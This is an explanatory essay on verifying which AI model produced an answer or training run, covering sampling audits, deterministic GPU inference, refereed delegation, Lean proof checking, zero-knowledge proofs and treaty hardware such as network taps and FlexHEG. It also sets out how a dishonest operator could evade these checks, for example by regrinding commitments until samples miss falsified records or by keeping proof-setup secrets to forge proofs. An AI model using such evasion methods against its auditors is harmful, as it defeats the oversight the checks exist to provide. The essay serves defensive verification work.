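Suppose an AI company answers a million prompts a day and records each prompt, the settings, the answer and the hash of the weights it used. Every night it publishes a commitment to all the records, such as the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks some records at random, reruns their prompts on weights that match the recorded hash, and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

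If a share f of the records is false, each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f. All k checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

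The total number of records hardly matters, so 459 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a million. But sampling is a poor way to find rare fraud. If the company falsifies a single record in a million, even 4,603 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. Customers can help by asking for proof that their own answers are in the tree and sending any answers they doubt to the verifier.

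The verifier needs a copy of the weights, which anyone can get for an open model. For a secret model, the company would have to give a copy to a regulator or let the verifier rerun the prompts in an enclave.

### Why the commitment comes first

If the company knew which records the verifier would check, it could make those accurate and falsify the rest. It therefore has to commit to all the records before the verifier chooses.

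Some designs save a round of messages by calculating the "random" choice from the commitment itself. The company can then falsify some records, see which records the calculation picks, and keep changing a trivial detail until the sample misses every false one. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured this attack on GPT-2, a small language model, and found that each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a sample would normally catch the fraud 99 times out of 100, the company would need about 100 attempts, which would take little more than a second.

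To prevent this, Lim and Yong require an outside service to record exactly one commitment per job before anyone knows the random number. If the company could register several commitments and choose one later, it would regain its advantage. The number can come from the auditor or from a public source that both sides named in advance. The company could also refuse to answer when it dislikes the sample, so the rules must specify what happens after a refusal.

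### When honest machines disagree

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling at the time. A different order can give a slightly different sum. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism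 Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another study, in which reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens when the researchers varied the GPUs and the number of requests processed together.

An honest company would therefore often fail a check that compared hashes of answers. One remedy is to allow a tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method in which the company and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The verifier feeds the company's answer into its own copy of the model and finds which token that copy would have produced at each position, given the company's text up to that point, so an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. If the tokens differ, a score measures how much higher the verifier's copy rated its own token than the company's. The verifier averages the scores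 and compares the result with a threshold based on machines known to be honest.

More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the real model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. The method also takes fairly little compute, since a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

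A dishonest company could still choose among two or three tokens at up to 2% of positions without being flagged. The threshold has to be looser if honest companies may use different chips. Karvonen and colleagues found that a small change in one model's randomness setting was harder to detect when the honest group included two types of GPU. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation in the model, based on the theory of rounding errors or on measurements.

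The other remedy is to make every machine add in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote GPU routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the chip handles at once. The routines slow down matrix multiplication, which is most of a model's work, by about 20%, and different types of chip can still produce different results. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by generating text at full speed, rechecking it with a fixed order of additions, and going back whenever the results differ.

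*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions so that different types of GPU produce identical results. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, RepOps made a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 58% slower at answering prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model took about twice as long as usual on a version of the A100 with more memory. RepOps worked only on one GPU at a time, while the largest models need many. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, which also aims for identical results across GPU types, but faster.

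Another option is to use whole numbers, because adding them involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) combines 8-bit whole numbers with scaling factors that are powers of two, so that different GPU routines can't round differently.

### Settling a dispute with one small calculation

Identical results make it possible for a weak computer to judge between two powerful ones. Canetti and colleagues proposed this method, called refereed delegation, in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to AI. Suppose two parties run the same training job of a million steps and end up with different weights. They settle the dispute like this:

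1. Each party sends the referee hashes of 100 evenly spaced saved versions of the model. The first 42 agree and the 43rd differs, so the results first diverged somewhere in those 10,000 steps.
2. Both parties repeat the 10,000 steps and send another 100 hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. They do this once more and find the first step where they disagree.
3. That step consists of many operations, mostly matrix multiplications. Each party sends hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
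4. If the inputs agree but the outputs don't, the referee repeats that one operation and sees who is wrong.

The two parties repeat only about 1% of the training, and the referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Sometimes the referee doesn't need to compute anything, because one party used the wrong operation or an input that contradicts its earlier hashes.

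The referee reaches the right result if at least one party is honest. If each of three parties is independently dishonest with probability 0.1, this method fails with probability 0.001, while a majority vote can go wrong with probability 0.028. Requiring all three to approve also fails with probability 0.001, but it lets a single liar block a true result, whereas the referee would rule against the liar.

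If all the parties agree on the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee never checks anything. Arun and colleagues warn that parties may collude or share faults, for instance by using the same data centre. At least two parties also have to do the whole job, which doubles the computation required, and fixing the order of additions may also slow each run. If the model is secret, the company would have to give the weights to at least one other party.

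### An untrusted author and a small checker

Some results are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can check with one multiplication.

With Lean, people can check a mathematical proof without trusting the person, search program or AI model that found it. Lean stores the finished proof as a long expression called a proof term, and its kernel confirms that every step follows a small set of rules. An MIT course (2026) compares this with cryptography and describes the goal of both as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search".

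The largest demonstration so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude. It was released only as Lean code, without a paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

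The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes the checks:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had examined before |
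| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, each using about 100 gigabytes of memory, and their exported proofs were identical |
| Does it prove that statement, with no altered definitions or extra assumptions? | Volunteers wrote the statement again in a separate file, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that it was the one Alpöge had proved |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Several independently written kernels checked the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof |

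The fastest kernel named, con-leche, took just over three minutes, and nanoda took about 28. Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or even understand the argument, to check the proof. Torres notes that the checks show the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written by hand. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

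### When the checker is wrong

The fourth question is necessary because people keep finding bugs in Lean's kernel, often with help from AI. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one in July 2026. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. A more serious bug, the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, became known within a week. It could also make comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, accept a false proof.

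Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five bugs that could make the kernel accept false proofs, including those two. Two of the five affected comparator. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, users can optionally add nanoda as a second kernel.

A second kernel is most useful if its code isn't copied from the first. According to the postmortem that skybrian excerpted, a kernel called lean4lean had the same bug as the official one because its developers had ported that part from the official code.

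The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. Nine of them still accepted at least one of the site's 97 false proofs. Not all 36 are independent of each other. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm are versions of the same program.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof that fits on a screen. The bug was in a function that extracts pieces of text.

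The discussion in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a prediction that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The Collatz disproof did not survive scrutiny, because any reviewer, including Claude, could see the cheat. A cheat may be harder to spot in a proof of 17 million lines. Kumar, who published the disproof, also co-wrote Candle, a checker with a mathematical proof of its own correctness. His company uses Candle, so he has a commercial interest in showing that other checkers fail.

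### Proving an answer from secret weights

Anyone can read a Lean proof, but an AI company wants to prove something about weights it keeps secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the running example, the statement would be "the weights with this commitment turn this prompt into this answer". If the evaluator published the same commitment after the tests, a customer could check the proof on a laptop and know, without trusting a chip maker, that the evaluated weights produced the answer.

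A method from 1977, Freivalds' check, shows how a verifier can check a calculation with less work than repeating it. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and checks whether

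W(Xr) = Yr.

This takes three million multiplications. If any entry in Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the company fixed Y before it knew r.

Here the verifier has to see W, which may contain the secret weights. Zero-knowledge systems avoid this. The company translates the whole calculation into equations, commits to the secret numbers in them and answers random challenges that it could almost never pass if an equation were false.

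Making these proofs takes far more work than running the model. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even the best techniques take at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program. The table lists some published times, including 2024 results quoted by Arun and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues. The times are only roughly comparable because the tasks and computers differ.

| Year | Task | Time to make the proof |
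|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One pass through a model with 125 million parameters | Over 1 minute |
| 2024 | One training step for a model of that size | About 15 minutes |
| 2024 | One pass through a model with 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes, plus 16 minutes to commit to the weights |
| 2025 | One token from a model with 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes |
| 2026 | Twelve requests to a model with 1.1 billion parameters | 3 minutes |
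| 2026 | Five of the 163 parts of a run of a model with 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes |

The 2025 system was slower than the 2024 one on a larger model, but it can handle many kinds of model.

The 2026 figures come from Lim and Yong. They found that the work of proving depends mainly on the size of the model and hardly at all on the length of the text, so proving several requests together saves work. Proving twelve requests separately took 6.5 times as much work as proving them together. In a simulated service, customers got their answers immediately and the proofs later. Checking took 0.6 seconds per request, and the system rejected an answer that the researchers had altered.

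For the largest model, Lim and Yong combined proofs with sampling. The company commits to the results at every boundary between the 163 parts. It then proves the first and last parts, plus three that a random challenge selects from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts is false, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, or 1.9%. Reaching a 50% chance would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and reaching 95% would take 160. At the same proving time per part, proving all 163 would take about 11 hours.

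The prototype isn't a zero-knowledge system yet, because it does nothing to hide the weights and its proofs may leak information about them. Enclaves reduce throughput by a few percent to a few tens of percent, so a company would for now use proofs only where the verifier refuses to rely on the chip maker. Proofs may already be practical for small models and occasional spot checks.

### Proving how a program was compiled

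The same mathematics can link a program to its source code. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* ran a small C compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that produces a proof of what it ran. This setup compiled 200 randomly generated programs and 52 source files from two widely used cryptography libraries. It rejected the result in every test where the researchers changed the compiler, source or output, or reused an old proof.

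For the random programs, a typical compilation took 79 seconds with a proof and about 0.009 seconds without one. Checking the proof took 50 seconds, over 5,000 times as long as compiling the program again. The verifier in these tests had the source code and the compiler, so recompiling would have been the better check. Proofs are more useful when the source is secret or the build is much larger. The slowest proof took 979 seconds, about 12 times as long as the typical one, but the slowest check took only about 19 seconds longer than the typical check.

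The verifier also has to agree on the compiler beforehand. If that compiler contains a backdoor like Thompson's, the proof will still be valid, because it shows only that the agreed compiler produced the program.

### A plan for frontier training runs

A large training run has millions of steps, too many to prove at these speeds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could reduce the extra cost during training to a few percent, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

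The company first commits to its data, the model's structure and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's device hashes the traffic between the company's machines. The auditor then picks a step at random. The company repeats that step from saved weights and proves that the committed data and weights lead to the committed results and the recorded traffic.

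Without the auditor's device, the company could invent records of a run that never happened. The scheme therefore still needs one trusted machine, but it belongs to the auditor. A cheaper version uses attested network cards instead, which again requires trusting a hardware maker.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of $2–10 million for a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give repeatable results, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The estimate excludes the cost of making proofs. The company would also have to store about 81 terabytes of data for 100 training steps of a 405-billion-parameter model.

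Nobody has built the whole system, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems. One is to work out exactly how each result inside the model should appear in the network traffic. Another affects large runs that split a single layer across several GPUs, because current ways of making this repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64–89%. The first version would cover only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. It would leave out models that use only some of their weights for each token, and later training by reinforcement learning, although both are increasingly important for the most capable systems.

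Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forecast 36 months for their own design, compared with six to ten years for developing special verification chips. The 36-month forecast depends on solving problems that they list as open.

### What a valid proof can still get wrong

Some proof systems depend on public numbers generated from a secret. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated these numbers on their own computer, which is fine for measuring speed but would be unsafe in a real audit. A company that did the same could forge a proof that any model had given any answer. Real deployments use a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret and then destroy it, so the result is safe if at least one of them is honest.

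The checking software can also contain mistakes even if the mathematics is right. The Lean postmortem described the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. Zero-knowledge systems have the same weakness, and the model must also be translated correctly into equations. A missing equation could let the company prove a false result without breaking any cryptography. Lim and Yong use equations that allow a small range of values in one operation, and they have not shown that every value in that range leads to the same answer.

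Finally, a proof may be correct but prove the wrong statement. Most of these systems can't use the rounded arithmetic of GPUs, so developers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. An early conversion by Lim and Yong produced nonsense. After they repaired it, the converted model and the original preferred the same next token about 85% of the time. If each token had an independent 85% chance of matching, only about 4% of 20-token answers would be identical. A proof about the converted model therefore doesn't establish that customers are getting the model described in the safety report, unless the evaluator tested the converted version too.

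## Checking between rivals who trust no common chip

Zero-knowledge proofs would suit two rival governments, since neither would have to trust the other's machines, but generating the proofs still takes far too long for the largest models. Suppose the United States and China agree to serve only AI models that have passed certain tests. Each government then has to check, inside the other's data centres, that the models being served are the ones that passed. Each can sabotage any chip it makes or handles, and each fears that the other will cheat and that the other's inspectors will steal its models. Enclaves don't help much, because at least one government would have to rely on chips from the other's companies.

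### Missiles in sealed canisters

Nuclear negotiators faced the same two fears. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages, and SS-25s left their factory at Votkinsk in sealed canisters. A canister could have held a banned missile, but the Soviet Union did not want Americans to open every one and study a permitted weapon.

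American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory and X-rayed containers big enough to hold an SS-20. The images showed enough to tell the two missiles apart. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits the treaty's success to this kind of equipment and notes that work on the equipment began years before the signing.

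Nuclear warheads are harder to check. A radiation detector can identify one, but its readings also reveal secrets about the design. Engineers therefore built the information barrier, a computer that analyses the readings and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed version of the readings.

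### Who supplies the box?

If the country that owns the warhead supplies the information barrier, the inspector has to worry that it gives a positive result whatever it measures. If the inspector supplies it, the owner has to worry that it secretly stores the readings. The inspector can't take the device home afterwards to examine it, because by then it may contain the owner's secrets.

One remedy is for the owner to supply several identical boxes, say ten. The inspector picks five at random to take home and dismantle, then uses one of the others on the warhead. If the owner doctored all ten, the inspector will find out. If the owner doctored only one, there is a 50% chance that the inspector takes it home and only a 10% chance that the inspector uses it.

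This works only if dismantling a box reveals tampering, which is realistic for a circuit that compares two numbers but not for a modern processor. Cankaya writes that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

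### Checking the checking equipment

Harack and colleagues apply this history to AI. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. They write that if states check each other with layers of hardware and software, "those stacks must themselves be verifiable".

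They suggest two ways to achieve this. Technical teams from the rival states could build and test the equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. Alternatively, they could publish the designs so that other governments, companies and researchers can look for flaws that even a great power might miss. Harack and colleagues favour large cash rewards, known as bug bounties, for anyone who finds an important flaw, and suggest raising the amounts as the design matures.

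Publishing a design may not expose a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that reviewers from each side demand a reason for every design choice, so that an unjustified choice is suspicious even if reviewers can't find a flaw in it.

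Harack and colleagues also recommend several overlapping sources of evidence. Besides network traffic, inspectors could monitor a data centre's power use, heat and sound, with a separate root of trust for each sensor. If a cheating state had a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, it would have a 1% chance of getting past both, unless a single failure, such as a bribed guard, compromised both checks.

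They doubt that rivals could soon agree on new security features inside AI chips, because chipmakers guard their designs and factories closely, and new chips would take years to replace old ones. Equipment elsewhere in the data centre, such as on the network cables, might take only months to design and install. It could also use older, simpler chips that inspectors can photograph and compare with a plan, though these are slower.

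### Three devices, one answer

In one scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, devices on the network cables compute hashes of everything the computers send each other. The verifier receives the hashes but not the data. If the two sides can't agree on a single device, each can install its own. Since both devices receive the same traffic and follow the same rule, they should produce the same hash. A third device from a credible outsider would help show which one is wrong. All three parties would receive an automatic alert if the hashes differed.

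Suppose the correct hash for a stretch of traffic is 5ac1.

| Audited state's device | Verifier's device | Third party's device | What the parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5ac1 | 5ac1 | 5ac1 | The record is sound unless all three devices share a fault |
| 77d0 | 5ac1 | 5ac1 | The audited state's device is probably faulty or dishonest |
| 5ac1 | 77d0 | 5ac1 | The verifier's device is probably faulty, or is sending out something other than the hash |
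| 77d0 | 5ac1 | e204 | At least two devices are wrong, and the parties cannot tell which |

The comparison also protects the audited state's secrets. Each input has only one correct hash, so a spying device can't replace the hash with stolen data without causing a mismatch.

Harack and colleagues propose that the two states jointly build and guard a data centre in neutral territory to find out what the traffic contained. The audited state would later bring the original data there. Software would confirm that the data matched the hashes and check it against the treaty, and only the results would leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The audited state would have to send its most valuable models to a building its rival had helped build.

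### The MIRI design

Cankaya tries to avoid relying on a neutral data centre or any digital device that both sides have to trust. The audited state's secrets do not leave its own building, even in encrypted form.

The design assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. It has to avoid detection every time, because the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it.

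Call the audited state A and the verifying state B. The system works like this:

1. B installs taps on the cables that connect A's AI servers to the outside world. Each tap cuts the traffic into slices and sends out a hash of each slice. Nobody can reprogram the tap, and it does not interpret what it hashes.
2. An optical splitter copies everything the tap sends, so A can recalculate the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
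3. A's equipment receives the hashes and transmits them afresh, which removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter sends a copy back to B's device, which confirms that A has not altered them.
4. A stores the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and keeps a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Whenever it likes, B chooses some hashes at random and sends its request through a link that carries signals in only one direction.
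6. A takes the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. They have different hardware, software and suppliers, and all receive the same data.
7. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and decides whether it complied with the treaty.
8. If all the computers reach the same verdict, a short message goes to both states. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

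For the running claim, suppose the model that passed the tests has weights with the hash 3ad9, which is on the treaty's list of approved models. B challenges one answer, and A supplies the prompt, the answer and the weights. B's computer hashes the weights, gets 3ad9, reruns the prompt and gets the same answer. If A had really used another model, with the hash 9e52, it would fail the check whichever weights it supplied. The hash 9e52 is not on the list, and the approved weights would be very unlikely to reproduce a long answer from the other model exactly.

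Because all the computers have to agree, A can't get a false claim accepted without B's computer approving it. B's computer also can't send out A's secrets, because A's computer would have to produce the same message. But either side can block a true verdict. A blocked verdict also gives B a tiny amount of information, so the two states would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

### Rerunning the job exactly

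This check requires honest computers to get identical results, but AI chips often don't. Cankaya's solution is for A to record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together keeps changing during normal service. A must also avoid operations whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Other hardware can then imitate the original calculation, including its rounding errors. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the software is not yet optimised for speed.

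B can check the answer that A claimed without building a powerful AI chip that it trusts. A small computer made in B can send the inputs to an ordinary GPU but withhold A's answer, so the GPU has to do the calculation to produce a match. The small computer then compares the two answers. As with Lean's kernel, the part that B has to trust is much simpler than the part that does the work.

The "Glass Perimeter" is a simplified version of the same design, named after the optical parts between the two sides. The verifier's machine hashes each answer separately, while Cankaya's taps hash slices of raw traffic because finding where one answer ends would require more complicated electronics. The Glass Perimeter also starts with only two computers in the sealed room and might bring in a neutral computer or a human team after a failed check. This leaves fewer machines to guard, but if the two computers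 disagree, their results alone don't show which one is wrong.

### Why glass is easier to trust than silicon

Both states have to inspect only the parts that control where signals go. The simplest optical splitter is made of glass fibres with their cores fused together, so that light entering one fibre leaves through two. It has no program or memory, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If the inspectors want to cut it open, they can swap in a replacement and take the original to a laboratory.

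Only one state has to trust each digital device. The other state treats it as hostile and monitors what it sends out. This is the design's main advantage over most nuclear information barriers, where both sides had to trust the same device.

Both states still have to believe several things that the optical parts can't establish.

| Subject | What state A (audited) must believe | What state B (verifying) must believe |
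|---|---|---|
| Computers | Its own computer in the sealed room is sound | Its own computer in the sealed room and its taps are sound |
| Buildings | Nothing leaks from the sealed room by another route | The servers have no connection that bypasses the taps |
| Checking software | It reveals only what the treaty allows | It recognises the violations that matter |
| Coverage | B will not use inspections as a cover for spying | A has declared all its relevant computers |

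Even a state's own computers are hard to trust. Cankaya advises a state to distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, and few countries could meet that standard for advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. But the small computers that make the comparisons could use older chips, which more countries can produce.

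The buildings need guards, cameras and sensors, because Cankaya doesn't expect seals alone to stop a capable government in the near future. The sealed room needs the strictest protection, since a leak of even a few bits from it could matter. It may hold only three racks of equipment, so it is more practical to guard this closely than a whole data centre.

### A trusted module beside every chip

The main alternative is to build a device that both sides trust and attach it to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, calls this a FlexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which can read all the data going in and out. The processor signs statements such as "this model took fewer than a given number of operations to train",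 without revealing the exact number or the model. Trying to open the enclosure erases the signing key.

A FlexHEG can also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above an agreed size, whereas Cankaya's system can only report a violation after it has happened. The states could require several governments to sign any change to the FlexHEG's rules.

But the FlexHEG design requires a complex electronic device that both rivals trust, which nuclear researchers have failed to build. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to establish that trust. States could review an existing security chip, such as OpenTitan. They could design a new one together, explaining each choice. Or they could give every device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ.

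With two processors, neither bloc has to trust the other's chip, and other countries can rely on the device as long as they believe the blocs won't collude. Both blocs must still trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In their example, doubling the equipment raises the cost of security from 5% to 10%, which they argue would not make the proposal unworkable.

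*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses having three processors decide by majority vote. This keeps the chip running when one processor fails, but a state might have to accept a verdict that its own processor rejected. The paper also warns that a compromised processor could sabotage the chip. If the device locks after every disagreement, either bloc could shut down the other's AI service. A disagreement in Cankaya's sealed room delays the verdict but doesn't stop the AI servers.

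The factories would need checking too. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of each bloc on site, sending chips to randomly chosen testing centres, and examining about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. If a batch of 1,000 devices had been doctored, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but it would almost certainly miss a single doctored device.

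Nobody knows whether the enclosure would withstand a determined government. According to *Technical Options*, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, hold the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is also unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these products do.

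| | Neutral data centre | MIRI design | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Devices on network cables, or enclaves | Taps on network cables | A processor beside each AI chip |
| Where the checking happens | A jointly built site in neutral territory | A sealed room in the audited state's data centre | Inside the enclosure |
| What both sides must trust | The neutral site and any jointly inspected equipment | Optical parts and physical security | The enclosure and, unless each bloc supplies its own, the processor |
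| Works with existing AI chips | Yes | Yes | In some versions |
| Can block a violation | Not by itself | No | Yes, if the states want this |

### Cost and readiness

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole system. Some of its parts are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, for instance, used 60 devices to copy and record traffic on its stock exchange network in Frankfurt. Other parts need new engineering, including a fixed-circuit filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya also lists basic open questions, such as how to install and power the taps securely.

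The design works better for models serving customers than for models in training. Text takes up little bandwidth, so the taps can handle it. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, and B would have to put the whole cluster behind one set of taps or sample much faster connections. A FlexHEG on each chip would be closer to the computation, which is an advantage if the treaty limits training.

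If zero-knowledge proofs improve, they could replace the sealed room. In 2024, proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took about 13 minutes. Even at that speed, 100 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a 95% chance of catching a state that falsified 0.03% of its records.

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build hardware that could satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

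Scher and Thiergart found most of the methods they reviewed years away from use, but they point out that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. Governments would have to accept more intrusion now than they would once the technical designs were ready. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that two governments that trust each other enough to allow such visits may not need a FlexHEG.

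### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps and modules provide no evidence about computers that have neither. A state could pass 10,000 checks a day at its declared sites while running a forbidden model elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to spot, and one training run could be split across many small ones, but only a few factories can make the chips. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory and then make sure each one stays where its owner says it is. For chips sold before the treaty, they would have to rely on declarations and inspections at first.

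Aarne and Petrie would add a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it. Harack and colleagues point to satellite images and power infrastructure as further evidence. None of this depends on the audited state's own equipment, so it meets the principle that roots of trust should be outside the audited party's control. It can suggest that a site exists but not show which model runs there.

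FlexHEG devices can encrypt a powerful model trained on them so that it runs only on other approved devices. A hidden cluster of ordinary chips could not use that model, though its owner could still train another.

### Telling a fault from cheating

Sooner or later a check will fail. In Cankaya's system, this can happen in three ways:

| What happens | Possible explanations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
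| A cannot supply the data, or the data does not match the hash | Lost or altered records | A fails the check |
| The rerun gives a different answer | False records, a technical fault, or a different job from the one A described | Investigation |
| The computers in the sealed room disagree | A fault or tampering in at least one of them | No verdict leaves, and an investigation begins |

A mismatch doesn't show why it happened. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. The checks stop deterring A if it can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every mismatch as a treaty violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

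Suppose B makes 10,000 checks a day and one honest job in 100,000 fails by accident. B will see about 37 false alarms a year. If A also cheats on one job in 100,000, the total number of alarms rises to about 73. B would probably notice the increase over a year but could not tell which alarms came from cheating.

Repeating a check helps because A's data has to match hashes that B already holds. If a computer in the sealed room made a random error, the error probably won't recur on the second attempt. But if the error happened in A's original calculation, every rerun will fail to match the record, even though A was honest. The investigators would then need maintenance logs, access to the machine, or more of A's data, each of which reveals more to B.

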